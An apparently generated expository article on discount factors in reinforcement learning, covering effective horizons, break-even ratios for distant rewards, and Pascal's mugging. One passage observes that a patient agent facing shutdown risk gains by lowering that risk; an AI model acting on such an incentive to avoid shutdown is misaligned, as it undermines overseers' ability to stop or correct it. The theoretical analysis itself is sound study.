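# The effective planning horizon of discounted agents, and when large stakes overcome it

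## Discounted reward and the agent that maximizes it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal called reward. In most of the theory, an agent multiplies each future reward by a weight that shrinks with delay, and it prefers the course of action with the largest weighted sum. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how fast the weights shrink. Economists use the same method to model how people choose between money now and money later.

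Researchers often estimate that such an agent looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. But as long as γ is above 0, rewards far beyond that distance still have some weight, and a large enough one may outweigh everything nearby. When this happens depends on exactly what the agent adds up.

### Agents, policies and returns

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the setting as a repeating cycle. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a reward, a single real number. For a warehouse robot, the actions are motor commands, the observations are camera images, and the reward might be 1 for each parcel it shelves. The reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. A step is one decision and has no fixed duration, so it may last a millisecond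 for one agent and a day for another.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The agent receives rewards step by step, so comparing two policies requires a single number, called the return, for the whole stream of rewards each would bring. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) points out that taking the largest reward at the next step will often lower the return. For example, a robot that never stops to recharge will shelve more parcels this hour but none once its battery is flat.

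The simplest return is the sum of all rewards, which works when the task has a last step. If the task never ends, a robot that receives 1 per step and one that receives 2 per step both have an infinite total, so the sum cannot rank them. Aslanides gives two alternatives. The first is the long-run average reward per step, which ranks the two robots correctly but is unaffected by any finite stretch, such as a thousand wasted steps at the start. The second is discounting, which keeps the sum finite as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

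### The discounted sum

Write r₀ for the reward at the present step, r₁ for the reward one step later, and so on. The discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

so a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Some writers begin the powers of γ one step earlier or later. Nothing hangs on it, since the change multiplies every weight by the same factor, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that rescaling all the weights together leaves the ranking of policies as it was.

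Suppose an agent has three steps left and two plans to choose from. Plan A gives rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Plan B gives nothing for the first two steps and 7 on the third.

| Plan | Rewards | Plain sum | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61 | 3 + 1 + 0.25 = 4.25 |
| B | 0, 0, 7 | 7 | 0 + 0 + 5.67 = 5.67 | 0 + 0 + 1.75 = 1.75 |

At γ = 0.9 the agent waits for the 7 because waiting has a slightly higher discounted return than plan A. At γ = 0.5 it takes plan A because plan A's return is much higher.

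One can also calculate a return backwards, because the return from any step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next. For plan A at γ = 0.9, the return is 1 from the last step, 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 from the second, and 3 + 0.9 × 2.9 = 5.61 from the first. Many planning and learning algorithms use this relation to avoid listing entire sequences of future steps.

When rewards are uncertain, as they usually are, the agent maximizes the expected return, which is the probability-weighted average of the returns from all possible outcomes. If the 7 in plan B had only a 90% chance of arriving, the plan would be worth 0.9 × 5.67, or about 5.10, and the agent with γ = 0.9 would switch to plan A.

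### Low γ, high γ and the word "rate"

With γ = 0, only the present reward has any weight, so the agent is myopic in the strict sense. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about one thousandth, so the agent discounts heavily but is not strictly myopic. With γ = 0.99, the same reward keeps 90% of its weight, and one a hundred steps away keeps 37%. With γ = 1, there is no discounting, and the sum of rewards can again be infinite.

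The term "discount rate" is used in two conflicting ways. In economics it measures how much weight a reward loses per step, so a high rate means a low γ. The rate is 1−γ, or ln(1/γ) if the loss is continuous; at γ = 0.9 these are 0.1 and about 0.105. Writers on reinforcement learning, however, often use "discount rate" for γ itself, as Lattimore and Hutter do in places, and Leike does too. A "discount rate of zero" can therefore describe an agent that weighs all times equally (the economist's sense) or one that cares only about the present step (γ = 0, a common usage in discussions of myopic AI), depending on context. Here "high discount rate" and "heavy discounting" both mean low γ.

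### Impatience or the chance of an ending

The obvious interpretation of γ is that the agent is impatient and cares less about later reward, as in the discounted-utility model that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937.

The same weights can arise without impatience. Suppose the process has a constant chance 1−γ of ending after each step, and no reward comes after it ends. The chance that it is still running t steps from now is γᵗ. An agent that values rewards equally at every delay, but accounts for the chance of never collecting them, therefore multiplies a reward at delay t by γᵗ. Lattimore and Hutter describe this as an agent that dies with probability 1−γ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. At γ = 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance of dying at each step and about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps.

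This survival reading goes back to the stochastic games that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953, in which two players' choices and chance together move play from one state to another. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Stochastic game*, gives Shapley's condition that the game has a positive probability of stopping at every step, whatever the players choose. Play therefore ends after finitely many steps with probability 1, and each player's expected payoff is finite without discounting. The simplest case is a constant stopping probability of 1−γ.

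An impatient agent in an endless world and a patient agent in a world that may end make the same choices as long as they cannot influence the chance of ending, but they make different choices once their actions affect it. A patient agent that faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step can gain by lowering that risk, because every later reward then becomes more likely. If an agent's γ of 0.99 comes only from impatience, it has no such risk to lower. When both effects are present, they multiply, so an impatience factor of 0.99 and a survival probability of 0.99 per step give an overall discount factor of about 0.98.

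*Time discounting and time preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of three decades of economic research on choices over time, separates time preference from the many other considerations that make people favour the sooner option. In reinforcement learning, one proposal drops the explicit discount because the environment can already contain both the risk of delay and any preference for early reward. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant but see a practical advantage in keeping the discount, since it gives whoever controls the agent an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

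### Why the weights are powers of γ

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ for each further step of delay. Unlike with most other ways of reducing weight with delay, the agent does not change its plans merely because time has passed.

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate time-inconsistent preferences with a common human pattern. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet when the thirtieth day comes they take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. An exponential discounter cannot reverse its preference this way, because each extra day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by the same γ. It takes the $110 on both occasions if its daily γ is above 100/110, about 0.91, and the $100 on both occasions if γ is lower. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1+κt), produces the reversal. With κ = 0.2, the $100 is initially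 worth 14.3 and the $110 is worth 15.3, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later the values are 100 and 91.7, so it takes the $100.

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weight depends only on delay, only exponential weights avoid such reversals. Lattimore and Hutter rederive the result for agents that act in steps. They first prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its later weights are a constant multiple of the weights it originally gave the same dates. If weight also depends only on delay, moving one step forward in time shifts the list of weights by one place. The shifted list can be a constant multiple of the original only if each weight is a fixed multiple of the one before it, which makes the weights powers of a single number.

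Leike weights rewards by time step rather than by delay, so the reward at step 500 has the same weight whether the agent considers it at step 1 or at step 499. Plans then stay consistent whatever the weights are. They can become inconsistent if the agent applies one γ to its whole future at one step and a different γ at the next. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies such agents, which in effect pursue a different objective at each step.

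None of this makes exponential discounting a requirement of rationality. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) stresses that economists adopted it because it is easy to work with, and quotes Samuelson's own remark on the "arbitrariness of these assumptions". Exponential discounting does, however, keep an agent's plans consistent over time. An agent that sets out towards a distant prize will not turn back halfway unless it learns something new.

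### Three things that go by the name of "the discount"

People speak of "the agent's discount factor" as if there were one. There may be three, and they need not agree.

γ can be part of the *objective*, where it helps define what counts as doing well, or a *setting of an algorithm*, which a programmer chooses to make a planning or learning procedure work better. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) calls the γ in the objective the evaluation discount factor and the γ in the planner the guidance discount factor. The problem specification fixes the evaluation discount factor, while the programmer is free to choose the guidance discount factor.

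Setting the guidance discount factor equal to the evaluation factor gives the best plans when the planner has a perfect model of the environment and unlimited computing time. Jiang and colleagues show that this can fail when the planner has to estimate its model from limited data. A lower guidance factor reduces the number of policies that could come out as optimal. At γ = 0 there is typically just one, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state, while for γ close enough to 1 nearly every policy is a candidate. With fewer candidates, the planner is less likely to overfit to chance patterns in the data. Their experiments used 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions each, and always scored policies with γ = 0.99. Planning with a lower γ could still give a better score, and the best planning γ rose as the amount of data grew. Designers use a low γ in such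 a planner to get better long-term results, so it does not show how much they value future reward.

Finally, γ can describe a *preference of the finished agent*, meaning how much it cares about later reward when it chooses. Whether training with a given γ produces that preference is an empirical question, and behaviour alone may not reveal the answer. The economics paper *Myopia and Discounting* models agents that are perfectly patient but can only simulate the future with noise. Such an agent sensibly adjusts its noisy estimates towards its prior expectations. If the noise grows with delay, the agent chooses as if it discounted. (When the variance of the noise is proportional to delay, the apparent discounting is hyperbolic.) An observer who sees the agent pass up a distant reward could easily mistake poor foresight for impatience. Better forecasts would reveal the difference, because they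 would make the agent act more patiently without changing its preferences.

An ideal maximizer of discounted reward has an objective that contains the discount factor γ, calculates without error using the same γ, and acts on the result. Most of the mathematics of discounting is about this agent, so applying its conclusions to a trained system requires a further argument.

### A routine and a prize

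A simplified version of the warehouse robot serves as a test case. The robot earns a routine reward of 1 at every step. It could instead work towards a prize that arrives t steps from now, and then return to its routine. The stakes ratio K is the size of the prize divided by the routine reward, so a prize of 50 means K = 50. The robot gives up some near-term reward by leaving its routine, and the discounted value of that loss is the decision gap δ.

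Suppose the prize is three steps away, and the robot gives up its routine reward of 1 per step while pursuing it. At γ = 0.9, the three missed rewards are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the prize has weight 0.9³ = 0.729. The robot stays with its parcels if the prize is 3, which is worth only 2.19 after discounting, but leaves them for a prize of 4, which is worth 2.92. At γ = 0.5, the missed rewards are worth only 1.75, but the prize's weight falls to 0.125, so the robot pursues the prize only if it is more than 14 times the routine reward.

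## What the figure 1/(1−γ) measures

When the robot left its routine for three steps at γ = 0.9, the missed rewards were worth 2.71. If it missed every reward from now on, the loss would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. This total is the effective horizon, which is why people say an agent with γ = 0.9 looks about ten steps ahead.

### The sum of the weights

Call the sum of all the weights S, so that S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … Multiplying every term by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is the same series without its leading 1. Subtracting leaves S − γS = 1, and therefore

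S = 1/(1−γ).

A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth as much as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted rewards of 1. At γ = 0.99, that is 100. The weight on each reward falls gradually from the first step, with no cutoff at step 100, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its full weight.

The survival reading gives the same number. The process has probability γᵗ of still running at delay t, and summing these probabilities over all t gives the mean number of steps it lasts, counting the present one. That sum is 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 the mean is 100 steps, but about half of all runs end within 69 steps and one in twenty lasts beyond 298. Like a life expectancy, the effective horizon is an average and not an upper limit.

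The discount weights from step n onwards add up to γⁿ/(1−γ), which is a share γⁿ of the total. At the effective horizon, n = 1/(1−γ), this share is 0.349 for γ = 0.9, 0.366 for γ = 0.99 and 0.368 for γ = 0.999, and it approaches 1/e as γ approaches 1. So when γ is close to 1, about 63% of the weight falls within the effective horizon and 37% beyond it.

### Half-lives and error bounds

Under exponential discounting, a reward n steps away has weight γⁿ, and steps n onwards carry a fraction γⁿ of the total weight. Most other definitions of the horizon come from setting γⁿ equal to a chosen value ε and solving for n, which gives n = ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ). Setting ε = 1/2 gives the half-life. Setting ε = 1/e gives 1/ln(1/γ), which is the mean lifetime when discounting is continuous and is about half a step shorter than 1/(1−γ).

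For any chosen ε, Leike defines the ε-effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the discount weight remains. Aslanides credits the idea to a 2014 article by Lattimore and Hutter. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses it. The paper multiplies returns by 1−γ so that they lie between 0 and 1, like the rewards, and notes that ignoring all rewards after the ε-effective horizon then changes the return by at most ε.

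Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, start from the error instead of the weight. Suppose no expected reward is negative or larger than Rmax. The rewards after the first T steps can then add at most Rmax × γᵀ/(1−γ) to the return. Kearns and Singh require this remainder to be no larger than an error ε and solve for T. They call the answer the ε-horizon time:

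T = (1/(1−γ)) × ln(Rmax/(ε(1−γ))).

For γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01, this gives 921 steps. The formula slightly overstates the number needed. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) uses the exact solution, which replaces 1/(1−γ) in front of the logarithm with 1/ln(1/γ) and gives 916.

| Measure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
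|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life (50% of the weight remains) | 6.6 | 69 | 693 |
| 1/ln(1/γ) (37% remains) | 9.5 | 99.5 | 999.5 |
| Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5% of the weight remains | 28 | 298 | 2,994 |
| 1% of the weight remains | 44 | 458 | 4,603 |
| Exact horizon time, error 0.01, rewards from 0 to 1 | 66 | 916 | 11,507 |

The horizon time is so long because the return can be large. At γ = 0.99, with rewards of up to 1, the return can reach 100, so an error of 0.01 is one ten-thousandth of the maximum, and the horizon time is the point at which one ten-thousandth of the weight remains. Unlike the other measures, it also depends on the largest possible reward, Rmax. At γ = 0.99, each tenfold increase in Rmax adds 229 steps, and the horizon time is not finite if rewards are unbounded.

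Papers define "horizon" differently. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses "effective horizon" for the half-life, as does *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, and "quasi-horizon" for 1/(1−γ). Kearns and Singh use "horizon time" both for their formula and for 1/(1−γ). *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) uses the length of a block of equally weighted steps whose average delay matches that of the discounted weights, which is 2/(1−γ) − 1. For γ = 0.99, a "horizon" may be 69, 100, 199, 298 or 916 steps, depending on the paper.

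### The assumption of similar rewards

The percentages above describe weights. They also describe the agent's return only if rewards are of similar size at all dates, and in that case the effective horizon predicts behaviour well. Suppose the warehouse robot can stop work to reorganize its shelves, after which it will receive a reward of 1.1 instead of 1 at every step for ever. A pause of s steps multiplies the later return by γˢ, so the pause is worthwhile if 1.1 × γˢ is above 1. At γ = 0.9, even a one-step pause is not worthwhile. The robot will accept a pause of up to 9 steps at γ = 0.99, and up to 95 at γ = 0.999. For small gains, the longest worthwhile pause is roughly the percentage gain times the effective horizon.

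The prediction fails if rewards grow over time. If the routine reward rises by 0.5% per step while γ stays at 0.99, each step contributes 0.99 × 1.005 = 0.99495 times as much as the one before. The return is then 198 times the present reward, and only 40% of it comes from the first 100 steps. If rewards grow by 2% per step, each step contributes more than the one before, and the sum is infinite. A single large reward can have a similar effect, since a reward t steps away is worth as much as an immediate one if it is γ^(−t) times as large.

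Even when rewards are similar in size throughout, a choice can depend on a small, distant part of the return. Suppose two plans bring identical rewards for the first 500 steps and differ only afterwards. At γ = 0.99, less than 1% of the total weight falls after step 500, but the identical rewards cancel, so an ideal maximizer chooses entirely by the later rewards.

### Tasks that need a longer horizon

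Hutter remarks that for any effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. In his example, a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

Chess is an awkward example of a limited planning horizon for an ideal maximizer of discounted reward. Suppose the only rewards are 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the opponent plays perfectly. A forced win in 60 moves then has a small positive return and a draw has a return of zero, so the agent picks the winning line at any γ above 0. The example better fits a program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead and stops, since it can miss a win beyond that depth. Lattimore and Hutter class such programs as constant-horizon agents, which give full weight to a set number of steps and none to later ones.

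Hutter's remark does apply to the ideal agent when it must choose between near rewards and distant ones of limited size. Suppose an agent can have 1 now or 2 later, and its designer wants the larger total. With γ = 0.99, the agent takes the 1 once the delay reaches 69 steps. Raising γ to 0.999 increases that threshold to 693 steps, but for any γ below 1 the agent still takes the 1 if the delay is long enough.

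Discounting has the same weakness in learning problems. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines whose average payouts it does not know. Trying an unfamiliar machine means giving up some reward now, and the discounted benefit of finding a better one is at most the improvement per step times 1/(1−γ). If the unfamiliar machine looks unpromising enough, never trying it is optimal under the agent's own objective. Hutter cites proofs that for any γ below 1, an agent that reasons perfectly from its prior beliefs can settle permanently on an inferior machine. Hutter instead proposes a weight that depends on the date, such as 1/(k(k+1)) for step k. The half-life at step k is then k steps, so the agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages. Hutter observes that people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead.

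An agent with a short effective horizon can still complete a long task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents Dreamer, a learning system with γ = 0.997 and hence an effective horizon of 333 steps. Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 steps, and a reward that far away has a weight below 10⁻³¹. But the agent must obtain twelve items in sequence, and rewards for the earlier ones lead it towards the diamond.

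### Search depth and other horizons

Dreamer also shows why the effective horizon differs from search depth, the number of steps a planner simulates before it acts. Dreamer does not search when it acts. In training, it simulates 16 steps at a time using a learned model of its environment. About 95% of the discount weight lies beyond those steps, and a separate neural network, the critic, estimates the return from that part.

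*TD-MPC2* (2023), a system for controlling simulated robots, searches only three steps ahead when it acts in its official configuration, then adds a learned estimate of the later return. Its γ for a widely used set of tasks is 0.99, so its effective horizon is 100 steps. Searching further can make a planner worse. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the search depth of a similar planner on four tasks without retraining it. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual depth of 6, because errors in the model's predictions compound.

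The search depth a planner needs depends on the discount factor if the planner has no estimate of what follows its last simulated step. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, for example, samples possible futures from a simulator, branching at every step, and assigns zero value to everything after the last step. To guarantee a nearly optimal action, it must therefore search at least as far as the horizon time, and its running time grows exponentially with depth. At γ = 0.99, the search would need hundreds of steps, which is far too many in practice.

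Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use "effective horizon" for a measure of how hard a task is to learn. It is roughly the number of steps one would have to search to find the best next action, if one judged each resulting position by playing on at random. They computed it for 155 deterministic game and maze environments. In about two thirds of these, the action that looked best under random play was optimal, so a single step of search sufficed. They set γ = 1 throughout, which makes 1/(1−γ) infinite for every task, but the horizon they measure is usually much shorter than the task itself.

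In AI evaluation, a system's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system can complete with a given reliability, often 50%. It measures ability and involves no discount factor. A system trained with a low γ could have a time horizon of many hours, while one trained with a γ close to 1 could have a time horizon of a few seconds.

### Why practitioners use it

Practitioners mostly use the formula in reverse, to turn a length of time they know into a γ. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*, trained controllers for a simulated engine in which combustion waves circle a ring-shaped chamber. The time between decisions varied from 0.25 to 8 units across their experiments, so a fixed γ would have covered very different stretches of physical time.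 They set γ to 1 minus the time between decisions divided by 10, which keeps the effective horizon at 10 time units. That meant γ = 0.975 for the fastest controllers and γ = 0.2 for the slowest, and training went better than with a fixed γ. (At γ = 0.2 the definitions drift apart: 1/(1−γ) is 1.25 steps, but 1/ln(1/γ) is only 0.62.)

Others choose γ based on the length of an episode. *TD-MPC2* sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the episode, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) uses the whole episode, so robots that make 5 movements per episode get γ = 0.8 and those that make 15 get γ = 0.93. It reports that this improves performance and stability. The two rules differ by a factor of five, which suggests that the formula is useful for little more than finding the right order of magnitude.

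Setting γ very close to 1 makes learning harder. An agent has to work out which of its earlier actions caused a reward, and as Holme and colleagues explain, a longer horizon gives it more actions to consider. A long horizon also makes a planner with limited data more likely to overfit, as Jiang and colleagues found. They left open whether the number of potentially optimal policies rises smoothly with γ or jumps. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a gradual rise, so γ can be tuned to control that number. *POMRL* (2022) defines an "optimal effective planning horizon" as the value of 1/(1−γ) that minimizes planning loss, and finds that this horizon lengthens as data accumulates.

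The clearest evidence that the effective horizon corresponds to something real in trained agents comes from OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 well enough to beat the world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) converts 1/(1−γ) to game time by multiplying it by 0.133 seconds, the length of each step. OpenAI's researchers took a skilled agent with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different values of γ. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains shrank at the longer horizons. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 steps, and a game can last tens of thousands. The researchers started with a skilled agent because they did not expect one trained from scratch to plan that far ahead.

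## How large a distant reward must be to decide the choice

Lengthening the horizon is one way to make a distant reward count. Enlarging the reward is another, and the discount weights determine how much larger it has to be. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a prize of K in t steps, and the choice changes nothing else. The prize has a discounted value of Kγᵗ, so an ideal maximizer waits when Kγᵗ is above 1, or in other words when

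K > γ^(−t).

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, the number of times larger the later reward has to be.

| Delay in steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 8 × 10²² | 152 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 23,000 | 2.7 |

At both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a prize one effective horizon away outweighs the immediate reward if it is three times as large. Ten horizons away, it must be about 38,000 times as large at γ = 0.9 and 23,000 times as large at γ = 0.99.

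Equivalently, the agent waits if γ is above K^(−1/t). *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where one branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the other leads to a jackpot. The paper's values for the jackpot branch match a reward of 200 four steps later, so K is 20 and the threshold is 0.47. At γ = 0.5, the effective horizon is only two steps, but the agent still chooses the jackpot because its discounted value is 12.5, which is more than 10.

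### The reach of a prize

Taking logarithms turns the condition into a statement about distance. A prize with stakes ratio K wins as long as its delay is shorter than

ln(K)/ln(1/γ),

which one may call its reach.

| Stakes ratio K | Reach at γ = 0.9 | Reach at γ = 0.99 | Reach at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 229 | 2,301 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 687 | 6,904 |
| 1 million | 131 | 1,375 | 13,809 |
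| 1 billion | 197 | 2,062 | 20,713 |

Each tenfold increase in the size of a distant reward, relative to an immediate one, adds the same number of steps to the delay at which it can still decide the choice: 229 at γ = 0.99 and 22 at γ = 0.9. Going from a thousandfold reward to a billionfold one therefore only triples that delay, and doubling the delay squares the break-even ratio. This slow growth supports the expectation that discounting keeps an agent focused on the near future, but it sets no upper limit on the delay. At γ = 0.9, a millionfold reward still wins from 131 steps away, which is 13 times the effective horizon, and for any delay there is a finite reward large enough to win.

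The two positions are compatible because a long enough delay makes any fixed prize too small to decide the choice, while a large enough prize can still decide it at any fixed delay. Designers who want far-sighted agents worry about long delays, as in Hutter's remark about horizons. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a proof that discounted learning can miss the optimal policy however close γ is to 1. For designers who want short-sighted agents, the concern is large prizes, and how serious it is depends on whether anything limits the size of the prize.

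Prizes may also grow while the agent waits. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives one rule for such cases across biology, economics and machine learning, which is that the agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and collect when the two rates are equal. If a reward starts from zero and grows by the same amount in each unit of time, its percentage growth falls as it gets larger. With a continuous discount rate of 0.05, the agent collects at time 20, when the reward's growth rate has fallen to 0.05. For any discount rate, the agent collects this kind of reward at a time equal to 1 divided by the rate. With γ = 0.99 this is 99.5 steps, which matches 1/ln(1/γ) in the earlier comparison of horizons, so the effective horizon is a good estimate of how long the agent will wait when rewards accumulate steadily.

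If a reward grows by a constant percentage each step and that rate is below the agent's discount rate, the agent takes the reward immediately. If the growth rate is above the discount rate, the agent waits forever, as Tannira and Bettencourt point out, because waiting one more step always looks better than collecting. At γ = 0.99, growth of just over 1% per step is enough to cause this. Even an agent that discounts heavily, with γ = 0.5, will wait forever if the reward more than doubles at each step.

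### Cheap preparation

So far the agent has given up a reward of 1, but the near-term sacrifice is often much smaller. The discounted prize must exceed the decision gap δ, which is the other option's discounted near-term lead. With K and δ both measured in units of routine reward, the prize decides the choice if Kγᵗ > δ, so its reach becomes ln(K/δ)/ln(1/γ). Cutting δ to a tenth therefore adds as many steps as making the prize ten times larger.

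The warehouse robot shows what this means in practice. Suppose it carries on shelving parcels but diverts a share s of its reward into building a better conveyor. After t steps the conveyor is ready, and from then on the robot earns K per step instead of 1, for good. (K is now a rate of reward that lasts, where before it was a single payment.) The routine alone is worth 1/(1−γ). The plan with the conveyor is worth

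(1−s)(1−γᵗ)/(1−γ) + Kγᵗ/(1−γ),

where the first term covers the t steps of preparation and the second covers everything after them. Multiplying both values by 1−γ and subtracting the routine leaves (K−1)γᵗ − s(1−γᵗ), which is positive when

K − 1 > s(γ^(−t) − 1).

If the robot stops work altogether, s is 1 and the formula reduces to the break-even ratio. For a one-off prize, after which the robot returns to its routine, the condition is K > s(γ^(−t) − 1)/(1−γ). With s = 1, γ = 0.9 and t = 3, the threshold is 3.7, which is why the robot in the earlier example ignored a prize of 3 but left its parcels for a prize of 4.

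The share given up makes an enormous difference. These are the thresholds for γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, ten times the effective horizon:

| Share of routine given up | Lasting reward needed, per step | One-off prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 23,164 | 2.3 million |
| 1% | 233 | 23,163 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | 232 |

In the last row, the robot leaves one parcel in 10,000 unshelved. Over all 1,000 steps, it loses a discounted total of about a hundredth of one step's reward. Only 0.004% of the total discount weight falls after step 1,000, but a later reward of about 3.3 times the routine one is enough to make up for this loss. Whether a distant reward decides the choice therefore depends on how much the robot gives up to get it, as well as on the reward's size and distance.

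Shrinking the sacrifice also has a limited effect. Reducing it by a factor of 10,000 adds 916 steps of reach at γ = 0.99, but only 87 at γ = 0.9. With the lower γ and the same 1,000-step delay, the robot would need its later reward to be more than 10⁴¹ times the routine before it gave up even one parcel in 10,000. The delay stops mattering only when preparation requires no sacrifice, as with the two plans that were identical for their first 500 steps.

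Tannira and Bettencourt treat exploration as an investment of this kind, with a small immediate sacrifice and a lasting gain. In their slot-machine problem, a safe machine pays a known amount on every pull. A risky machine either pays 1 on every pull or never pays, and a single pull reveals which. Suppose the safe machine pays 0.5 and the risky one has a 2% chance of being good. Trying the risky machine gives up 0.48 in expected payoff on that pull. In return, the agent has a 2% chance of earning an extra 0.5 on every later pull, an expected gain of 0.01 per step. At γ = 0.99 the discounted gains add up to 0.99, so the agent tries the risky machine. At γ = 0.9 they add up to only 0.09, so it stays with the safe machine. Tannira and Bettencourt express the threshold as the risky machine's Gittins index, the safe payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between the two machines. If the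 risky machine has a chance ψ of being good, its index is ψ/(1 − γ + γψ), which is 0.67 at the higher γ and 0.17 at the lower one.

### Unlikely prizes and Pascal's mugging

If the prize arrives only with probability p, and the agent otherwise gets nothing, the prize's expected discounted value is pKγᵗ, so the prize must exceed γ^(−t)/p. A one-in-ten chance of success shortens the agent's reach by as much as a tenfold cut in the prize, which is 229 steps at γ = 0.99. For the robot with the cheap conveyor, a project with a 1% chance of working (and no loss beyond the effort if it fails) needs a later reward of 233 times the routine, instead of 3.3 times.

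Delay and improbability are interchangeable in this formula. At γ = 0.99, a guaranteed prize 1,000 steps away is worth as much as about a 1 in 23,000 chance of the same prize now. So an agent that discounts and sees an enormous distant prize faces the same problem as an agent that does not discount and sees an enormous unlikely one, a case philosophers have argued about at length.

The best-known case is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky (2007) introduced in *Pascal's Mugging* as a problem for agents that give simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. A few symbols can describe an enormous payoff. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, which Yudkowsky uses, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of threes that many levels high. Adding another arrow barely lengthens the description, so it barely lowers the probability, but it makes the payoff vastly larger.

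Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises to return the next day and grant him 1,000 quadrillion happy days by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He also doesn't believe in temporal discounting, which the mugger says "makes things easier". The expected gain is then 100 happy days against a loss of one. Pascal maximizes expected utility, and his utility has no upper limit, so he hands over the wallet.

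Discounting does little to protect Pascal from a mugger who promises a huge future reward in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal gave each day 0.99 times the weight of the day before, an endless run of happy days starting tomorrow would be worth only 99 times as much as one happy day today, and a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of that is not worth a wallet. But this result depends on a limit to how good a single day can be. The mugger also claims to be able to grant any finite amount of utility, and if all of it came tomorrow, discounting would reduce its value by only 1%. If it all came in a year, the mugger would have to promise about 39 times as much to make up for the discount.

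Delay differs from improbability in that the probability Pascal assigns can depend on the size of the promise. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing back ten times the money, and a much lower chance of bringing back 2,000 times the money. If his credence always fell faster than the promises grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. The discount weight γᵗ depends only on the delay, so a large enough prize can always outweigh it. A distant prize can also be nearly certain. *Pascal's mugging*, a topic entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using the term for high stakes alone, since a mugging also requires a very small probability. By that definition, an agent that waits 1,000 steps for a near-certain fortune is not a case of Pascal's mugging.

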